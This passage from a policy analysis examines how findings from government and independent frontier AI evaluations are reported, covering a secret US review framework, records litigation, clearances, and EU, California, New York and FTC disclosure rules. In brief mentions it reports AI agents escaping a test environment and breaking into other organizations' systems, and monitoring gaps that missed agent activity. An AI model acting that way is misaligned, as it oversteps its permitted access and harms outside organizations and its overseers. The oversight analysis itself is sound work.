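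Shen (2026) noted in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the Kimi K3 report did not name the leading American models. CAISI had named American models in an earlier report on Kimi K2 Thinking, which listed OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4 separately, with scores of 73.5 and 46.9 on the Cybench hacking challenges. Averages like those in the Kimi K3 report would have hidden this large gap between two American products.

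The institutes tested the American models with some safeguards off, which an ordinary customer cannot arrange, so the developers almost certainly cooperated and may have asked for anonymity. CAISI may also have omitted the names because of the June direction, or by its own choice. The published averages are useful to a policymaker who wants to know how far China is behind, but a hospital choosing between two American models cannot tell from them which is more dangerous.

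### The framework of August 2026

On August 3, a White House official told Axios that the framework had been complete by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, the White House went over the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Three people told Axios that the administration planned to give details only to participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*).

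People briefed on the meetings described some of its contents in Axios' *Scoop*:

- It covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, and only those with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define either criterion.
- It disclaims any restriction on open models that are already out.
- During the review, a covered model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees may use it and detailed logs of who does.
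- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, so no single office controls it.

Officials at the meeting reportedly also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Testing near-final models would make the results more relevant to the launch than those from the unfinished o1 were, but would leave less time to fix a serious problem.

Most of these terms concern who may handle the model. The accounts do not cover who at the company receives the findings, how soon, or whether the company may repeat them. The secret review also excludes open models, so it covers the models that outsiders find hardest to test themselves.

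### The records litigation

On August 7, Protect Democracy requested the text of the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the framework (*Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight*, 2026). It made the same requests about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the administration had launched in July under the same order.

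Protect Democracy argued that the government's recent conduct made the need for the records urgent. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models within ninety minutes, citing its power over exports. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30. A developer that saw this may find it hard to refuse a voluntary review. In its lawsuit, the nonprofit called the arrangements a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

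Protect Democracy sued on September 1 and asked for a preliminary injunction (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Within two weeks the White House science office had produced 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*) learned little from them except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

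Protect Democracy then narrowed its request in a joint filing with the government on September 15. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which came to 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had struck in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarized the government's index, which describes each record without revealing it:

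| Record | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, here the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and the government wrote that the trusted partners came from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. The government claimed privileges for presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice under Exemption 5. It also said it could not reasonably separate and release any part of the records. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by November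 6.

The claim under Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with what the White House official told Axios in August. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and the official defended keeping the framework private by saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official may have been speaking imprecisely, or only part of the document may be classified. Officials may also have classified it later, which the rules allow even after a FOIA request if a senior official personally directs it. If the whole text was already classified on August 4, the company staff who reviewed it would normally have needed security clearances.

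The claim about internal deliberations also looks weak for a finished framework that officials have shown to companies. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the privilege for internal deliberations does not protect rules an agency has adopted. But Protect Democracy has to defeat every exemption the government claims, and courts usually defer to the government about whether disclosure would endanger national security.

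### The arguments for and against secrecy

The administration has argued for secrecy mostly in the October letter, where it warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It has not publicly explained the danger in detail, but some risks are easy to see. A foreign intelligence service could use a detailed report on models' hacking skills to choose which one to steal. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train its model to score just below it. Attackers with a list of trusted partners would know which organizations had early access to a powerful hacking tool.

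The Congressional Research Service warned that concentrating sensitive model details and threat data in government systems could attract hackers. This is a good reason to protect the material and to limit how many officials receive it.

Critics object mainly to secrecy about the rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, as quoted by Forlini, called the decision "baffling" and opposed "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world". Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel on the case, told Marcus that secrecy invites corruption, abuse, and mistakes that outsiders could have caught. Allen argued that the administration had already used its regulatory power to reward and punish companies, and so had not earned the public's trust.

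Some critics worry that officials might alter or mute the center's results to please the technology industry, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The story contrasted AI testing with car safety testing, in which government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the data.

The administration's case for secrecy is strongest for transcripts, test tasks and the threshold. It is much weaker for the reporting terms, because a foreign hacker gains little from knowing that a developer must receive its results within ten days. Agencies have published the terms of classified testing before without revealing any results, in the Commerce and Energy departments' 2024 MOU, which covers tests for nuclear risks.

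### Who inside a company may read a classified result

Under the general rules, a person may see classified information only with an official finding of eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know. The finding of eligibility, usually called a security clearance, follows a background investigation. The need to know is judged separately, and means that the person requires that particular information for a government-authorized task. A developer's chief scientist with a top secret clearance for a military project would therefore not automatically be entitled to see the NSA's assessment of the company's next model.

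Senior people must still meet all three conditions. Directors who are not US citizens generally cannot get a clearance, though they can receive a limited authorization in rare cases.

Companies that handle classified information must follow the National Industrial Security Program's operating manual, which is a federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117. The company itself first needs a facility clearance, an official finding that it may have access to classified information. Three of its officials must then hold personal clearances at the same level as the company's:

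- the senior management official, who has ultimate authority over the company's operations and is often the chief executive
- the facility security officer, who runs its security program
- the official responsible for guarding against insider threats

The government agency overseeing the company's security decides which other senior people need clearances, and generally includes the chair of the board. The remaining directors can either get clearances or accept formal exclusion. To exclude them, the board passes a resolution that names them and affirms that they will not have, and do not need, access to the company's classified information. The resolution must also establish that their positions do not enable them to harm the company's classified work.

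A company can also exclude its parent. If a subsidiary does the classified work, the parent must either hold a facility clearance or pass a resolution excluding itself from access to the classified information. A developer that received its test results through a cleared subsidiary could therefore keep them from the parent's entire board, including the directors who oversee the launch.

Some cleared companies under foreign ownership must appoint cleared outside directors and create a permanent board committee of cleared members to oversee the protection of classified information. American developers could set up a similar committee to receive test results, although the rules do not require companies without foreign ownership to have one.

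It is not known whether Part 117 applies to the results of model testing. The regulation covers companies that the government has cleared, and a developer does not become one just by letting officials test its model. It would need clearance if the government wanted to send it a classified assessment. That could happen without a defense contract, because the regulation also provides for a Homeland Security program that shares classified information with operators of critical infrastructure. Developers that work for the military may already have facility clearances. Executive Order 14409 does not mention clearances or directors, and no public document establishes that any director has been cleared to see a model's test results or excluded from seeing them.

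Suppose the NSA found that an unreleased model could break into a power company's network, and told the developer's chief executive, who has a security clearance. The chief executive could recommend a delay to the board but could not give the classified reason to directors without clearances. Those directors would have to trust the recommendation or ask the NSA for an unclassified summary. The NSA could, for instance, write that the model had serious hacking abilities and needed stronger safeguards, without describing the attack.

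The developer could also test the model itself. Officials can generally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so the results of a company's hacking tests on its own model would normally remain unclassified, and the company could show them to every director. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts certain information about them no matter who produces it. A private test might miss what the NSA had found, and an executive who knew the classified findings would have to avoid revealing them through the choice of what to test.

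## Whether confidential reporting makes testing more useful

Classification is the strictest form of confidential reporting. CAISI and UK AISI also keep many unclassified findings between themselves and the developer, and there is a practical argument for doing so. It has three premises:

1. Developers give evaluators deeper access when they expect the results to stay private.
2. Some findings would help attackers if evaluators published them.
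3. Developers act on private findings before they release a model.

If all three are true, confidential reporting makes the tests better and the models safer, so the public benefits without seeing the results. But if developers ignore private findings, giving testers deeper access does little for the public.

### Whether secrecy leads to deeper access

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain why a developer might want secrecy. They studied assessments in which outside evaluators work inside a company with access like an employee's. These evaluators are more likely than others to find something the developer would rather not publish, such as that a monitoring system the company had publicly vouched for missed an AI agent's unauthorized actions. Their records may also end up in court. A federal court, for example, ordered the bank Capital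 One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

While assessments are voluntary, developers can avoid these risks by refusing to be assessed. Charnock and colleagues therefore think keeping findings private may make developers more willing to take part. They still recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, because they consider the risk of exposure largely unavoidable in any meaningful scrutiny.

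Evaluators also have secrets, such as private test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues for protecting both sides' privacy when the model is proprietary.

There is good evidence that deep access improves testing. Anthropic gave government testers versions of its models without safeguards, documents on how the safeguards worked, and live scores from its classifiers, the programs that screen for harmful content. Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that deeper access "enables more sophisticated vulnerability discovery". The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes such access as necessary for this testing. But neither post attributes the access to a promise of confidentiality.

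Developers have sometimes given evaluators access without getting much secrecy in return. For METR's Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared nonpublic information and let METR publish without their approval, though METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI kept more control this time. According to Charnock and colleagues, it could redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the work, but the evaluators still could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The comparison is rough because the two projects had different purposes, but it suggests that letting a developer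 redact findings does not guarantee access for evaluators.

Secrecy also did not guarantee UK AISI access to new models. The institute had seen Anthropic's systems at several stages of development and published little about them. But eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that the institute did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release. The White House's request that US agencies test first may have mattered more than any promise UK AISI could make.

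The premise that developers give evaluators more access when reports are confidential is most convincing for trade secrets. A developer has good reason to hide how a safeguard works, but an evaluator can keep that secret and still publish how often the safeguard fails.

### Findings that would help attackers

Few people would dispute that some details should stay private, such as a working jailbreak for a model on sale, which anyone could follow. Private findings can still leak, for instance if hackers break into an evaluator's network. The British defense think tank RUSI (2026) consulted 39 experts on such dangers and mapped the risks of different kinds of evaluator access.

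Most of the danger in publishing a test comes from revealing its method rather than its conclusion. The institutes' 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, disclosed that the safeguards had failed but not how. The danger also usually falls once the developer has fixed the weakness. It is therefore a reason to withhold methods, and sometimes to delay a report, but it doesn't justify permanent silence about results.

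It is harder to decide whether to keep a finding confidential when other developers' models may share the weakness or when it has no quick fix. A jailbreak that one developer has blocked may still work on a competitor's model, so publishing it could put the competitor's customers at risk. But if it stays secret, the competitor may never learn of the weakness. If a model can help design a dangerous pathogen and its weights are already on the internet, the developer cannot remove that ability from the copies people have downloaded.

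### What OpenAI and Anthropic fixed in 2025

On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses that CAISI and UK AISI had found in their products. These accounts are the best public evidence of how developers respond to private findings.

| What the institutes tested | Who was told | Speed of the fix | What the developer published |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent (CAISI) | OpenAI; office not public | Within one business day | Number of flaws, what an attacker could have done, and success rate |
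| OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse (UK AISI) | OpenAI, including technical teams, at roughly weekly meetings | Not public | Number of reports ("more than a dozen") and types of fix |
| Anthropic's classifiers (CAISI and UK AISI) | Anthropic's technical team, with daily contact at critical times | Not public | Five kinds of weakness and some of the changes made |

ChatGPT Agent browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. CAISI found two flaws that could have let a sophisticated attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI reported the problem immediately.

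OpenAI quickly fixed the flaws CAISI found, but apparently not before release. CAISI used early access to the product to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. OpenAI did not say when CAISI found the flaws, so it is unclear how long customers were exposed.

UK AISI's work is better evidence of fixes before release. From May 2025, it attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI tested them again. This cycle continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI very probably made some of the improvements before each launch, but it did not say when it made each one.

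Anthropic also gave the institutes early versions of its classifiers before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and the testers found weaknesses both before and after deployment. Anthropic patched some of them, and it restructured its safeguards after one jailbreak to address the whole class of attack. It was still using another jailbreak to improve its defenses when it published the post, which shows that a developer can acknowledge a finding before it has finished responding to it.

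The public has little independent confirmation of any of this. OpenAI relayed UK AISI's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, but the institute's own post referred readers to the companies for details. Two weeks later, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) also referred readers to the companies.

These accounts are good evidence that developers act on at least some private findings. But the companies chose which cases to describe, and neither mentioned a finding it had declined to act on. They could also fix all of these weaknesses without delaying a product. Neither company reported a finding that called for a long delay, which would be a harder test of whether developers act on private findings.

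Confidentiality may have sped up the testing, since neither side had to prepare each finding for publication. But a developer can also fix a problem privately before the tester reports it publicly. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found a bug that left some AI agents' activity unmonitored. Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours, and METR later published the finding.

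### The Belfer Center's count of company responses

Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for a wider pattern in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study that the Harvard research center published on November 18, 2026. They began with 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and narrowed the findings in steps:

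- The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.
- Of these, 211 were adverse findings from tests of an identifiable developer or model that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.
- Of the 211, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.
- Of the 179, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate response on the public record.

A mitigation counted as a response only if it was specific, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly credit the evaluation. Only 25 findings led to a mitigation that met these criteria. Casper and colleagues also looked for effects on government policy and documented them for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

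A company that fixed a problem quietly, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded, so the 86% figure does not mean that developers ignored 86% of serious findings. If OpenAI had never written about the two flaws CAISI found, the researchers would have had no evidence of its one-day repair.

The sample also includes only published reports, so it excludes findings that reached a developer privately and stayed private. Developers may respond to those more often, because an institute that has a working relationship with the developer can explain the problem and check the repair, or less often, because nobody outside is watching. We can't tell which from this sample. Deciding whether a response was "proportionate" also takes judgment, and another team might classify some responses differently.

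Casper and colleagues conclude that there is limited public evidence of developers consistently responding in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. They suggest formal rules for response and follow-up, like those in industries such as food, drugs and finance. Casper also co-wrote the paper on embedded assessments, so the two works are not wholly independent. No developer is known to have replied publicly to the study.

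### The argument for publishing

Critics of confidentiality object that without a public record, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer fixed a problem privately or left it unfixed. A hospital choosing a model cannot learn whether the developer repaired a weakness that a government tester found. Researchers cannot learn which kinds of findings lead to changes, and evaluators cannot easily tell whether a developer ignored a rival evaluator's warning.

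Developers can also cite testing without revealing the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms. By some analyses, the quality of reporting has declined. A statement that government experts tested a model may reassure customers even if the experts found serious problems.

Outside testing may also be less common than such sentences suggest. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. It identified few outside evaluators, some of which received funding from the developers they helped evaluate. These figures cover only what companies and evaluators disclose, so they would exclude a confidential government test that no system card mentions.

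The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by evaluators they chose. "Entirely" is too strong, since CAISI and UK AISI also test models, but developers still decide whether to give them access. The Federation's September memo proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies, so that developers could not pick lenient ones.

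Public reports also help a developer's directors, who can read them without waiting for management to pass them on and compare them with what management told them. If findings stay private, directors depend on the managers whose decisions they are supposed to check. The reported halt to CAISI's reports on leading models removed one source independent of management. Still, a developer can give its directors a report that the public never sees, and the joint reports of 2024 came out too late to inform a launch decision. Publication is therefore more useful to directors as a check on management than as a warning before release.

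### The Federation of American Scientists' October proposals

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a Federation of American Scientists memo dated October 9, 2026, Mingyan Liu asks how the government could make its classified testing more credible without publishing the results. Liu objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors.

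Liu proposes that the Defense Department hand the testing to federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These nonprofit centers already handle classified work and do not depend on developers for money. For each standard, a center would report whether a model exceeds the threshold or that the result is undetermined. The center would send this classified report, including its methods, results and limitations, to the agency that sponsors it, and the NSA's director would make the final decision. Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to covered models.

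The memo argues that secrecy can reduce access to models. Developers cannot see what the government is testing for or check whether it treats all companies alike, so they may decide that a voluntary review is not worth the time. This is plausible, but it applies when officials also keep the tests from the developer. Keeping a developer's results from its competitors has a different effect.

The research centers could catch technical mistakes, but they would not close the gaps in reporting. The classified report would go to an agency, and the memo gives neither the developer nor its directors a right to see it. The public would learn how officials choose trusted partners but nothing about a model's results. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would also fund the centers, so they would be more independent of developers than of the government.

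Cost is another obstacle. The Federation of American Scientists suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year, at least three times the annual budget of NIST's testing center. No developer or official is known to have replied publicly.

### Terms between secrecy and publication

Evaluators and developers can also agree to delay publication, so that the evaluator tells the developer first and the public after a fixed period. Security researchers already do this with ordinary software, and Google's Project Zero team normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw. When a fix is possible, the delay gives the developer time to make it before attackers can learn about the flaw from the report. The deadline also encourages the developer to act, although it puts little pressure on the release decision if it falls after the launch. Delayed publication does less to persuade developers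 to give evaluators access, because findings that would embarrass a developer still come out later. The deadline has to apply even if the developer has fixed nothing, because otherwise the slowest company would get the longest secrecy.

A report could have a public summary and a restricted annex for the more sensitive findings. In the version Charnock and colleagues describe, the summary covers the main findings and the evaluators' access, uncertainties and recommendations. The supporting evidence could go in the annex. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes sending the full record to the company and to a body that oversees evaluators. Under that proposal, a business using the model would get the findings relevant to its own use, without the developer's trade secrets.

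This option protects dangerous details and trade secrets, so it answers the concern about attackers and much of the concern about access. It does not protect a developer from a damaging conclusion. The two sides could also disagree about what belongs in the summary. A developer might want to leave out a near miss because nobody was hurt, even if it exposed an important weakness. The summary would encourage fixes only if it listed the recommendations the developer had not yet carried out.

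The least revealing option is to state only that testing took place and whether concerns remain. This best meets the premise about access because nearly all the findings stay private, and it gives attackers very little information. Charnock and colleagues warn that a bare statement that a review occurred could mislead readers into thinking the model had passed. Saying whether concerns remain reduces that risk and puts some pressure on the developer to act before release. But "concerns remain" could describe a minor bug or a reason to stop a launch, so the evaluator would need a short severity scale and the right to choose the rating.

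An evaluator could combine these terms by publishing a statement on launch day and a summary 90 days later, and keeping the annex private for as long as it would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues also consider an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings but not of the fact, purpose and dates of the assessment. A cautious developer might agree to more access on those terms. The public would still know that an assessment had taken place and could ask why no findings followed.

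## What the law requires to be disclosed, and to whom

A developer is normally bound by a publication deadline or a requirement for a public summary only if it has agreed to one. But the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 already require large developers to disclose certain information about risk, and New York's RAISE Act will from January 1, 2027. None of the three laws requires an outside evaluator to report its findings to anyone.

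### What the AI Act makes binding

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55, which Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces, gives the developer of such a model four duties:

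- evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack

A developer can meet all four obligations in Article 55 of the EU AI Act without an outside tester. The Act's preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing" and adds "as appropriate", according to the European Commission's *Recital 114*. Article 55 does not require developers to publish their results, but they must keep technical documentation that includes their evaluation results and describes any external adversarial testing, and give it to the AI Office on request.

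Article 78 requires officials to keep the information they receive confidential, including trade secrets. It also lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality arrangements, so the Commission could share a result with another government, much as UK AISI's findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet were shared with the US government in 2024.

These duties have applied since August 2025. According to the law firm Cooley, amendments in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but did not change these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says that providers of models released before August 2, 2025, have until August 2027 to comply.

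The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes its powers to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. A developer that ignores a demand or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out its evaluations. They would work for the Commission, so the developer would have no contract with them that it could use to control what the Commission learned.

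The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the office had sent requests on issues including security and "external evaluation". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews story, reported that the requests to the two companies concerned agents that had broken into other organizations' systems. The office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were among those sent in August, and the answers are not public.

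Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that this leaves a gap for models that misbehave in internal tests. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, and the preamble calls for evaluations before a model's first release. The gap is therefore clearest for models that are never released.

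### What the Code of Practice adds

Outside evaluators have a much larger role in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. The code is voluntary. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a developer may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance with the Act or show compliance by other adequate means. A developer that breaks a commitment in the code therefore does not automatically breach the Act, but it loses its easiest way to prove compliance.

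Signatories to the code must have qualified independent outsiders evaluate a model unless one of two exceptions applies. The first covers a model at least as safe as one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the code. The second covers a developer that searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. That developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

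An evaluator counts as independent only if it does not depend financially on the developer and is free from the developer's control "in reaching conclusions". Letting the developer veto publication does not obviously violate this requirement, since the evaluator can still reach its conclusions freely.

Signatories report to the AI Office through a Model Report, which is due by the time the model goes on the market. It must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and whether and how outside evaluators' input informed the decision to proceed. Three other terms affect whether an evaluator's own report reaches the office:

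- The developer includes any available reports from its outside evaluators, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A strict nondisclosure agreement could therefore keep the evaluator's text out, even though the developer would still have to supply the relevant results.
- The developer may redact the Model Report only where national security laws require it. If the NSA had classified a finding about an American model, the AI Office might never see it.
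- A developer that the office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version has to explain the decision to proceed, but it need not include the outside evaluators' reports, which could then arrive three weeks after the launch.

The public gets much less. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would weaken safeguards.

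The code gives better terms to evaluators who study a model after its release. Signatories must give an adequate number of them free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer may not block or delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, except in rare cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. OpenAI's right to block some of METR's conclusions had no such time limit. But the code's limit appears in its rules on monitoring released models, and its section on pre-release evaluations has no equivalent.

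The code also assigns duties to the "management body", which for an American company means the board and top executives. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, and they are presumed to have done so properly if, among other things, they give it to a specific board committee or a suitable independent body. Someone must also assure that committee or body that the company's risk procedures are adequate, with external assurance "as appropriate". This comes closer than anything in the Act to requiring that a board receive evaluators' findings. But the assurance covers the procedures as a whole, so a committee could receive it every year without reading an evaluator's finding about a particular model.

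Martino Lena argues that access to documents is not enough, because developers also choose what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and nobody compels them to disclose these as choices. The code partly addresses this by having signatories keep a record of key decisions, which the AI Office can request but the public would not see.

### What California requires

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A very capable model can fall outside the definition if its developer trained it efficiently.

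The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report with summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. The law does not require the developer to hire an evaluator or publish an evaluator's report. A sentence such as "two outside organizations tested the model for biological risks" might satisfy the requirement to disclose evaluators' involvement.

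The duty to summarize results is more demanding. If a developer's framework includes an outside test in the developer's risk assessment, the summary should cover the test's results. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that called the risk negligible despite having a credible report to the contrary could violate that rule, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

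An earlier version of California's law would have required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. The enacted law has no such requirement. Other states may require such audits, since Huxiu discusses an Illinois AI safety act and mentions annual third-party audits in state legislation.

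Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

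Both kinds of submission are exempt from California's public records law, but the office can pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. In documents they publish, developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the character of the redaction and justify it as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

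### Employees' warnings and California directors

SB 53 is the only one of the three laws that requires a company to pass employees' warnings to its directors. A large developer must give certain employees a way to report anonymously that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. It must update an employee who makes a report monthly on its investigation and response. At least once each quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

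The channel covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Outside evaluators are not employees, even when they work on site with company logins, so METR and Apollo staff working inside developers have no right to use it. The rule also does not require their reports to go to directors, even when the findings are alarming.

An employee can close the gap. If a safety researcher reads an evaluator's report, believes in good faith that it reveals such a danger and submits it through the channel, the disclosure must reach the directors. This depends on the researcher's judgment, so a finding that the whole safety team considers manageable will not reach them this way.

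The quarterly schedule also works better for problems that develop slowly than for launches. But the law sets only a minimum, so a company could forward urgent warnings to its directors the same day.

### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law covers frontier models that developers make available in New York and uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

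The transparency reports required by New York's RAISE Act match California's, including the statement on how far third-party evaluators were involved (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two laws' requirements for these reports identical). The laws differ mainly in what goes to the state. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the RAISE Act, and developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York's general records law already lets agencies withhold trade secrets and information whose release would substantially harm a company's competitive position.

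The final text of New York's law omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. New York therefore has no counterpart to California's rule that employees' warnings go to directors every quarter. The new office can make rules, so developers may eventually have to report more than the statute requires.

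### What the FTC can demand

An authority with investigative powers can obtain records that no disclosure law covers. On October 14, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, of more than 50 pages each. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Twelve days later, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). People at other AI companies received similar demands.

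The FTC uses compulsory demands to obtain documents, information and testimony, and its AI investigations are nonpublic, according to the New Hampshire Banking Department's *FTC authorizes compulsory process for AI-related products and services*. A company can ask the commission to narrow or withdraw a demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. A promise of confidentiality to an evaluator is not a valid reason to refuse, and nondisclosure agreements usually allow disclosures that the law compels. A developer could still withhold privileged communications with its lawyers, and it could not give a classified assessment to FTC staff who lack clearances.

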